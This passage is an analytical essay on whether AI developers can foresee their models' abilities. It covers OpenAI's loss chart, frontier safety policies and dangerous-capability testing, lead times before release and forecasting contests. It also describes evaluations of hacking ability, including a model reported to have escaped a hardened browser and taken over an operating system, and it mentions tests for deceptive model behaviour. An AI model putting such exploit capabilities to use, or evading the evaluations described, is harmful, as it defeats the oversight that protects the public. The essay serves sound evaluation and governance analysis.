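Pachocki reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is another name for it. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The table converts his figures assuming he uses natural logarithms, as is usual for loss. The fourth column gives the typical probability (the geometric mean, $e^{-L}$) that the model assigned to the token that actually came next.

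| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
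| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Not known |

These seemingly small differences in loss separate models as far apart as the original ChatGPT and one that answers open research questions, because they add up over the many tokens a model predicts. Over 100 tokens of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher than a model with a loss of 0.99 does, since $e^{100 \times 0.23}$ is about $10^{10}$.

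Forecasts based on loss therefore have to be extremely precise. Snell and colleagues achieved a margin of 0.1, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's code. Losses on different texts aren't strictly comparable, but an error of that size could easily make a forecast assign an ability to the wrong generation of models.

### Knowing the loss without knowing the abilities

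Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these particular losses. The Free Press Journal reported that he expects more such abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. That range is about as far below the 0.76 model's loss as GPT-4's loss was below GPT-3.5's.

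Pachocki had reasons both to play up and to play down his foresight. He was presenting the loss as the best guide to AI progress, but unknown abilities strengthen the case for the limits he was proposing. The scores that OpenAI published in 2023 are better evidence that the loss doesn't reveal which abilities will improve. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the log-perplexity fell by about 0.08, while scores on various exams and contests changed by very different amounts. The table gives GPT-4's results without image input, for a fairer comparison.

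| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| US bar exam (out of 400) | 213, about the 10th percentile | 298, about the 90th percentile |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
| AP Calculus BC, a college-level school exam (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| Codeforces, a programming contest rating | 260, below the 5th percentile | 392, below the 5th percentile |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
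| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 36 |

OpenAI found that these exam results came mainly from pretraining. GPT-4 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions before and after post-training with human feedback. The exam results should therefore probably be compared with the fall in loss, and no one could have inferred from a correct forecast of that fall that the bar exam score would rise sharply while the AMC 10 score stayed about the same. OpenAI published advance predictions for HumanEval but none for these exams.

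Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, went further than Pachocki. In a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart. This seems right for the abilities Pachocki lists, but it isn't true of every ability, since OpenAI's HumanEval forecast tied a coding score to an amount of computation before GPT-4 existed.

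In an interview from about March 2026, published by The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype*, Pachocki called mathematics the company's "North Star" for reasoning models because its problems can be arbitrarily hard and still have checkable answers. He said the models were already moving into research-level mathematics, and he expected their general intelligence to keep improving over the following months. He considered the ideas that internal models had contributed to OpenAI's research very small compared with what he expected later.

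OpenAI had also been testing its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year when it moved to the model at 0.76. Answers to long-standing questions then began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki had foreseen this kind of ability but could not have said when it would arrive. That is a milder surprise than an ability nobody had thought to look for, and because OpenAI was already running the test, it could notice the change immediately. Mint's article *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives a similarly mixed picture. Researchers inside the companies could see that the next generation of models would count the letters in "strawberry" correctly while the public was still joking about the failure, but progress in mathematics as a whole came much faster than they expected.

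It is less certain that the ability began at 0.76. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had solved ten open problems. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of its existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a commentator quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Sol and Anthropic's Fable then proved one of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, in their ordinary chat windows.

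HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reported that Microsoft has since measured its own MAI-2 Base at 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If both reports are accurate, at least part of the ability was available at a loss of around 0.82, and people had missed it because nobody had asked the model the right question. However, the people who made the later attempts had the advantage of already knowing that the problem could be solved.

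Claims about mathematical ability also need some caution. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, in October 2026, released 722 manuscripts by the model, in 372 families of related results, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Counting each family as one problem, the model succeeded on roughly one in eleven. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, complained in *Slopocalypse* that the release was sloppy and disorganised, and passed on other mathematicians' reports that some of the proofs were wrong. If the model had the same chance of solving every problem, it would solve none in about 38% of ten-problem tests.

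### What the loss leaves out

The most serious objection to using loss as a guide to ability is that it doesn't reflect reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches models to work through a problem at length before answering. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own chart, although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In those years, its models went from scoring 36 out of 150 on the AMC 10 to reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone inside OpenAI who watched only the loss would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

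Pachocki acknowledges this weakness. In a passage that Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces, he wrote that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. He argues that pretraining creates an ability and later methods only bring it out. On this view, GPT-4 could already reason productively in writing in 2023, and OpenAI spent the next years bringing out that ability.

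That fits simple reasoning problems, which GPT-4 could often solve already. It seems very unlikely that GPT-4 would have solved olympiad problems in any practical number of attempts. Much of the progress after 2023 therefore probably created new abilities. If so, the loss can predict only some of the abilities that matter.

The figures may also be misleading. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the code into tokens. OpenAI used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of about 200,000 from GPT-4o onwards. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change.

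Suppose GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 per token on a 1,000-token file, or 910 in total. If the newer tokenizer splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have a loss of 910/950, or 0.96 per token. It would look worse by 0.05, more than half of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The figure of 950 is invented, but an effect in this direction would make the flat stretch of the chart after GPT-4 look flatter than it was. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

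OpenAI also acknowledged that it had little held-out data, which makes small differences between models less reliable. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI reported that its loss curve had accelerated steeply in 2026, and attributed this mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to automation. If the shape of the curve partly reflects the choice of tokenizer or test set, the acceleration is weaker evidence that the models are about to acquire new abilities.

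The test consists of code, so it is a poor measure of the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, as Pachocki conceded. Its scores are also hard to compare across rival companies, which train on different mixtures of data. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind point out that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. Microsoft's AI chief says in the same article that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable, even though Microsoft had run its own model on OpenAI's test data.

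Some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so the loss has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects measured progress to slow as models approach this floor, while smaller gains correspond to larger leaps in ability. The size of the effect depends on where the floor is. If it were 0.60, going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed 21% of the avoidable loss, and a future drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44%. If it were 0.30, the figures would be 12% and 15%. The same future improvement could therefore be about twice as significant as the step to GPT-4 or only slightly more significant, and OpenAI can't yet tell which.

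### GPT-4.5 and hopes that were too high

Insiders can also expect too much. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much larger successor to GPT-4. By the company's convention, each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in scale, so half a number would mean about tenfold. In his notes, *GPT 4.5*, Glenn Lockwood quotes a discussion among OpenAI staff about the model's pretraining. One participant said two features define the GPT models: developers can predict the test loss, and a lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways he called intangible and mysterious. The staff still regarded the company's internal code as their best held-out test, and joked that a model *is* its loss on that code.

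In November 2024, The Information reported that some OpenAI employees saw a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to the new model, then code-named Orion, than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion wasn't reliably better at some tasks, including coding. Bloomberg reported the same month that Orion had fallen short of the performance OpenAI wanted and struggled with coding questions it hadn't seen in training. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, so the reports show that some insiders were disappointed but reveal little about what the company as a whole had forecast.

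If these accounts are right, OpenAI's staff could predict the loss, but the model's abilities improved less than they had hoped for at that loss. The people with the best information were surprised, though in the opposite direction from the usual capability surprise, in which a model does better than expected.

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses on OpenAI's 2026 chart, although GPT-5.5 came out at least a year later. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and OpenAI had become much better at reasoning training by the time of GPT-5.5. So GPT-4.5 may have had potential that OpenAI didn't yet know how to use, and users would have judged the same pretraining result very differently depending on what OpenAI did with it afterwards.

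Developers choose which scaling predictions to publish. OpenAI described its successful forecasts for GPT-4 in detail in the model's launch paper, but the public first heard of the disappointment over GPT-4.5, then called Orion, through leaks. Companies have little reason to announce that a model fell short of its forecast, so the published predictions probably make developers look better at forecasting than they are.

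## When developers knew, and when they said so

Developers decide which forecasts to publish, but they have less control over which dates become public. A company may state in a safety document when it tested a model, an executive may mention in passing when it was trained, and staff may leak a project's name long before the product appears. Outsiders can use such dates to estimate lead times. They can also compare developers' published warnings with what happened afterwards.

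### Testing a model before it is finished

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a policy that lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. For each ability, the policy sets a level at which the company must add safeguards. Staff test versions saved during training, as well as the finished model, to find out how close they are to those levels.

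Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published with the model in February 2025, describes tests on six snapshots: an early one with very little fine-tuning, two "helpful-only" versions, two release candidates and the final model. Developers train helpful-only versions to answer requests that a public model would refuse. Without them, a model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus would get the same score as one that doesn't know how. Staff tested each snapshot on hacking, autonomous work and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, with and without its extended reasoning mode where possible.

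Some snapshots did better on CBRN and others on hacking or autonomy, so Anthropic gave its chief executive and board the highest score any of them achieved. This is a cautious rule, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If six equally able snapshots each answered 100 questions, with a 50% chance of getting each one right, the best would score about 56 on average.

In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with and without the model's help. These trials resemble the real danger more closely than a quiz does, but they are too expensive to repeat on every snapshot. Anthropic ran them only on an earlier snapshot, then checked that the final model's scores on the automated tests fell within the range of earlier snapshots' scores.

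OpenAI also tests during training. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company wrote that these tests give "early and regular snapshots" of what a model can do. Google tests at regular intervals, and again when a model seems to have improved exceptionally. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that Google leaves a safety margin by setting an alert threshold well below the dangerous level, which it calls a critical capability level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

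As a hypothetical example, suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 60 and no model has ever gained more than 15 points between rounds. With the alert threshold at 45, a model that scores 44 should have no successor above 59 before the next test. The margin would fail if a successor gained 25 points. Google assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly, which it calls "approximate continuity", but this is disputed. The later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is a little more careful and describes a breach between tests as unlikely.

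Google's published hacking scores show gradual gains. On a set of 102 attack exercises, the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. A few months later, a version with a stronger reasoning method solved 73 easy, 13 medium and 3 hard ones, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Google judged that both models had reached the alert threshold for helping attackers but not the critical level.

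### What "cannot rule out" means

In these policies, "we cannot rule out a dangerous capability" means that the tests no longer show that the model lacks it. Many people would misread the phrase as an admission that the model has the capability.

The reason lies in how the tests work. Google's model cards explain that its multiple-choice questions on weapons cover knowledge that is necessary for causing severe harm but not sufficient. A model that fails is therefore less likely to be dangerous, whereas a model that passes may or may not be. Suppose testers think beforehand that there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model has the ability is

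$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.28.$$

After a failure, the probability is about 0.03. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model's failure on such a test is reassuring, while a pass barely changes the estimate. Once models pass all the easy tests, a company has only harder and slower ones left, and "cannot rule out" becomes the natural conclusion.

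Under its policy as it stood in 2025, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Its stricter standard at the time, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), was meant to stop people from stealing a model or using it for catastrophic harm. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use CBRN weapons.

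In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed those safeguards. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers had told Anthropic that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the model and might go back to the weaker protections. It also said that assessments take longer as models approach a threshold, so the uncertainty is greatest when outsiders most want an answer.

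OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a rare case in which a company said publicly when it reached a conclusion about a model's capabilities. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that tests over the previous few days had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

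OpenAI then collected stronger evidence, which it described on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. The company worried that information about those flaws had been in the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outscored OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

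OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical 25 days after saying that it could not rule this out. The rating still involved some judgement, because the definition requires "many" hardened systems and the worked examples in the post concern browser software and one operating system. But those examples show the dangerous ability itself, so they are more direct evidence than any multiple-choice score on weapons knowledge.

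### Lead times for particular models

The dates for GPT-4, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview in the next table come from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are based on a January 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had trained the model 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, and he didn't say which he meant.

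| Model | What had happened inside, and when | What outsiders got, and when | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished pretraining, about August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | A forerunner known as Q* existed by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic trained it, between January and April 2024 | Releases, June and October 2024 | 2 to 5 months, or 6 to 9 |
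| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic began using it internally, 2026 | Test results, without general release | About 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra (hacking) | OpenAI concluded that it might be Critical, 6 August 2026 | Public notice, 7 August 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-6 Astra (hacking) | The same conclusion, 6 August 2026 | Release, 3 September 2026 | 4 weeks |

The intervals in the table start from different kinds of event, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Only Astra's rows start from a test result. GPT-4 finished pretraining in August 2022. Since its exam performance came mainly from pretraining, OpenAI could have measured it that month, but no published document shows that it did. OpenAI may also have known less then than its later report suggests, because working out how to prompt a new model takes time.

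The ten-month figure for o1 is an even less certain measure of how long OpenAI knew. Press reports in November 2023 named a project called Q*, which shows that OpenAI was working on something like o1 by then. But Q* may have been more like the checkpoint that scored 12 in the invented Larkfield example than the one that scored 64. Seven and ten months are therefore best read as upper limits on how long OpenAI knew of the particular abilities it announced. It may have expected such abilities for longer. OpenAI registered its forecast of GPT-4's programming score before the model finished training, and researchers who had seen the early reasoning results must have had some idea of where the method could lead.

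Astra shows that lead time has to be measured separately for each ability of a model. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first described Astra when it announced the model's ten mathematical results, days before the hacking notice. So the company knew that Astra was very strong at mathematics before it had finished the hacking tests. A single date for when OpenAI knew about Astra would be wrong for at least one of the two abilities.

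The date of a model's newest training data also puts a rough ceiling on how long the pretrained model existed before release, because developers cannot pretrain on text that has not been written. Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge ran to January 2025, and Google released a first version in March, so the ceiling is two to three months. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet on public text up to November 2024 and released it in February 2025, so its ceiling is about three months. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives March 2026 as the end of Gemini 4 Argon's knowledge. Google announced that model on 30 September, so its ceiling is six to seven months.

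These upper limits can be much too high. GPT-4 was released a year and a half after most of its data ended in September 2021, but the pretrained model was only about seven months old at release. The limits can also be too low if the developer added newer text after pretraining. Short limits are still informative, since Google could hardly have held back a finished Gemini 2.5 Pro for half a year.

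Test results can also come out later than the model. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before any information about its safety tests, as Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* pointed out in 2025. When the results came, they included the hacking alert. If Google already had that result at release, the public used the model for weeks without knowing that it had set off an internal warning. In the same article, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that companies should disclose capabilities closer to when they notice them, to give everyone else longer to prepare.

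### What an insider's information is worth

Shlegeris estimated the insider's advantage in months. He compared having a job at a leading AI company, with access to its secrets, to knowing now everything he would know about AI some months later. He estimated that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the head start were about 2.5 months. The median answer of the company employees he had asked was similar, but he wasn't very sure of the figure and called for a proper survey.

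The estimate is low partly because he is already well informed. He reads what companies publish, hears rumours and talks to their researchers. He thinks a technical employee closes more than half the gap in knowledge between someone like him and the chief executive, but learns little about rival companies beyond gossip. A legislator who follows AI through the newspapers would learn far more from the same job.

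His figure of 2.5 months combines several kinds of private information that companies hold. He considers the most important to be how they train models to behave well, what goes wrong when they do, and how their leaders react to evidence of trouble. He ranks knowledge of capabilities second and technical advances in architecture and algorithms third. The figure would therefore match how far ahead insiders foresee new abilities only by coincidence.

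On capabilities alone, he thinks employees no longer learn much sooner than outsiders. He cites GPT-4 and o1 as models that were kept secret for a long time, but argues that competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after training and testing them. He considers Mythos a partial exception, because Anthropic had no plans for a general release but published test results after a month. He also lists cases that surprised employees, including the public's reaction to ChatGPT.

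Technical secrets have occasionally mattered. In 2022 Google's DeepMind published the finding that developers should train models on far more data for their size than was usual, but people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this. Shlegeris thinks knowing it would have helped outsiders forecast progress. OpenAI was also secretive about using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason in writing, though Shlegeris has heard that it wrongly assumed other companies already knew. Both are now public. He suspects that fewer such secrets exist today, partly because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best private ones, even though their developers had less computation and worse data.

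An average of 2.5 months can come from a very uneven pattern. An employee might learn almost nothing useful for a year and then learn of something like Q* ten months before everyone else. Those rare long secrets matter more than the typical short ones to a government that wants to prepare for a particular danger.

How much a month's lead matters also depends on the speed of progress. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every six months, someone 2.5 months ahead would know of systems that handled tasks about a third longer. If it doubled every month, the tasks would be more than five times longer. Shlegeris expects the lead itself to shrink in the near term and then perhaps to grow sharply. A company whose AI systems were speeding up its own research might get so far ahead that it felt little pressure to release anything and could keep its best models for internal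 work, and rumours might stop too.

He gives a less dramatic reason why outsiders could lose sight of models. Companies earn more from finished applications than from raw access to a model, and an application can hide what the underlying model is doing. New laws, pressure from employees or a visible accident could lead companies to disclose more. California already requires quarterly reports to the state on risks from internally deployed models. On balance, he expects the leading company to become more opaque, and fears that the public might be consulted only after irreversible decisions have been made.

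### Public warnings and what followed

Developers have sometimes warned that a dangerous ability was coming before they rated any model as having it. Six such warnings from 2025 and 2026 are specific enough to check.

| Date | Warning | Outcome | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic: "substantial probability" that its next model may need ASL-3 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, but did not apply it to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 | Precaution; Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed it |
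| Spring 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the hacking alert, and models might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future | Gemini 3.1 Pro still below the critical level in February 2026; restricted access for Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 | Open |
| June 2025 | OpenAI: upcoming models will reach High in biology | OpenAI treated later launches, including GPT-5.5, as High | Treated as High |
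| August 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert and needed more study | Gemini 3.1 Pro below the CBRN alert in February 2026 | Not borne out by February 2026 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI: planning as though each new model could reach High in hacking | OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in February 2026 | Treated as High; Astra later exceeded it |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in hacking | OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 | Demonstrated in OpenAI's own tests |

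Anthropic's warning was the most testable of the forecasts about future models, because it was about the next model. The outcome seems to confirm it, but Anthropic influenced the outcome. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were needed. Opus 4 would therefore have had ASL-3 safeguards across a wide range of test results. Its higher weapons-related scores are better evidence that Anthropic had judged the trend correctly. In a 2026 review of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it had been improving the ASL-3 safeguards since activating them, so it had not used its option to drop them.

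OpenAI's June 2025 notice on biology was firmer than Anthropic's: OpenAI said its upcoming models would reach the High level, though it gave no date. High in biology means that a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's most capable models at the time, such as o3, were still below that level. The company later wrote that it was "treating" GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry, as it had done for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had therefore correctly predicted its own ratings, but that doesn't settle whether novices could do more harm with these models. In June 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rest on assumptions about weapon-making that are hard to test.

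In its December 2025 hacking warning, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved 27% of a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden token to find, in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved 76% in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and said it was planning as though each new model could be High, meaning that it could break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. Axios presented this planning assumption as a likelihood in its headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

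About two months later OpenAI deployed a model that it treated as High. The warning was accurate, but it is only weak evidence that OpenAI foresaw something outsiders couldn't. It was based on the scores of models already on sale, and anyone who compared the 27% and 76% scores could have expected the next model to be considerably better. For readers who had not noticed them, the hacking gains of late 2025 were closer to overlooked than undisclosed.

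Google's record is the most mixed. Transformer quoted the company as warning that Gemini could reach the critical level for hacking in the "next few months", while the 9 May 2025 update of the model card reads "in the foreseeable future". Google may have softened its wording, or Transformer may have taken the phrase from elsewhere. Nine months after that update, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the newest model was better at hacking than its predecessor and was still past the alert threshold, but had not reached the critical level.

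The warning may have come true with Gemini 4 Argon. Google first gave the model only to trusted cybersecurity partners because of its hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* (2026). By Mowshowitz's summary, Google's safety assessment cannot rule out that Argon has reached various thresholds. If hacking is among them, Google's position on Argon resembles OpenAI's on Astra in early August, and outsiders can again see only a precautionary restriction. Google's engineers were using Argon for their daily work before the announcement, so the company had some lead time, though there is no public date for when it began.

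Google's early alert for CBRN risk can switch off even as its models' general ability rises. In August 2025, Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in some weapons scenarios to count as an early alert, and that further study was needed to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. Six months later, it placed Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model tested mainly in its own Deep Think mode, below the alert threshold. The newer model seems unlikely to have known less about weapons. Google may have changed its tests or its idea of what attackers need, since it had described its evaluation process as evolving. An outsider who treated the alert as a measure of general ability would have been misled.

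Google sets its alerts well below the danger level to make them go off early, so false alarms like this one are expected. The companies also define their levels differently. In February 2026, Google judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its critical level for hacking, and OpenAI deployed a model that it treated as High. That could mean that OpenAI's model was better at hacking, that OpenAI's level was easier to reach, or that the company was quicker to take precautions.

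Astra is the strongest case in the table because OpenAI's published evidence for the Critical rating included working attacks. It also involved the least foresight. When OpenAI gave notice in August, it already had the model and had tested it within the previous few days, so it was promptly disclosing an uncertain result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, called Astra its first model to reach the Critical level. The public had about four weeks' notice before the release.

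### Precautions, forecasts and missing warnings

Most of the outcomes in the table are decisions by the company that issued the warning. It defined the level, chose the tests, scored them and announced the result. Wildeford says AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". A company that warns about a dangerous ability and then adds safeguards will appear to have predicted correctly even if the ability never existed. A precautionary rating shows that the company was unsure, and the more cautious the company, the better its record of warnings will look.

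It is also hard to tell a forecast from a late disclosure. Anthropic warned in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that its next model might need ASL-3, and it released Opus 4 three months later. Pretraining alone takes weeks or months, so Anthropic was probably already working on Opus 4 when it wrote the warning. It attributed the warning to its recent CBRN testing and did not mention results from Opus 4. OpenAI was also testing models during training when it predicted High ratings in biology. If such a warning draws on an unreleased checkpoint, the developer is presenting an ability it has already measured as a prediction. That is more useful to outsiders than silence, but it shouldn't count as evidence that developers can predict abilities before training.

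The larger gap is the abilities for which nobody issued a warning. Suppose a company publishes five warnings in two years and all five come true, but 20 other important abilities arrive in that time without a warning. The company would have announced only a fifth of the abilities in advance. The table can help show how often warnings come true, but not what share of abilities companies announced in advance, because there is no public record when a company considers a warning and drops it, or when an ability never occurs to its staff.

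The policies also limit what the companies look for. Google's 2025 tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, machine-learning research and deceptive behaviour by the model, and Anthropic's covered a similar list. An ability outside these areas does not trigger an alert. Even within these areas, the public record is incomplete. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a system card, so outsiders were not told whether there was anything to warn about.

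## Forecasting surveys: who was surprised by the same results

Companies choose what to warn about, whereas the organisers of a forecasting contest ask everyone the same question, decide in advance how to settle it, and score the answers afterwards. Contests can therefore show how much the same result surprised different groups, although few people from the companies that produced the results have taken part.

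### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems with free-form answers, on which the best system then scored 6.9%, and MMLU, the 57-subject exam. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the predictions for the first year with the results.

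| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters gave a range as well as a best guess. The MATH and MMLU results fell in the far tail of that range, while the other two were less extreme. On MATH, the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that prediction surprisingly bold.

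Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which explains some of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without that limit. Its members thought the record score had only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 50.3% by 2026. Steinhardt suspects that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, though he had only anecdotal evidence. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

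The size of the surprise also depended on the closing date. Google published the 50.3% score, by a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. Google's researchers must have had the score before they published it, so the capability was undisclosed for a short time. We can't tell from the contest whether the score had surprised them too.

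In July 2022, Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023. The results fell near the middle of his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH (where the record was now 69.6%) and the 66th for MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) ranks the forecasters from best to worst, with Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about level at the top, followed by AI experts from a separate tournament, that tournament's superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier contests), and Hypermind. The ranking covers only two benchmarks, and he had to judge the tournament's forecasts before their closing date.

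Hypermind's forecasters clearly overlooked an existing capability when they predicted MMLU scores. When Steinhardt checked in the summer of 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, but combining Minerva and Chinchilla, two models their developers had already described publicly, would have given 74.2%.

GPT-4 set the MMLU record that settled the question. Commenting on Steinhardt's post, a reader who had entered both the Hypermind contest and the tournament wrote that they had declined to answer the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public". Another reader would have preferred them to bet on it and make the forecast more accurate. A third replied that OpenAI's employees and testers have a duty to keep its secrets. If insiders generally decline to answer such questions, the published forecasts reflect only the expectations of people who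 don't already know the result.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The tournament Steinhardt used for comparison took place in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects from AI to nuclear war. By 2025, the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI.

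| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
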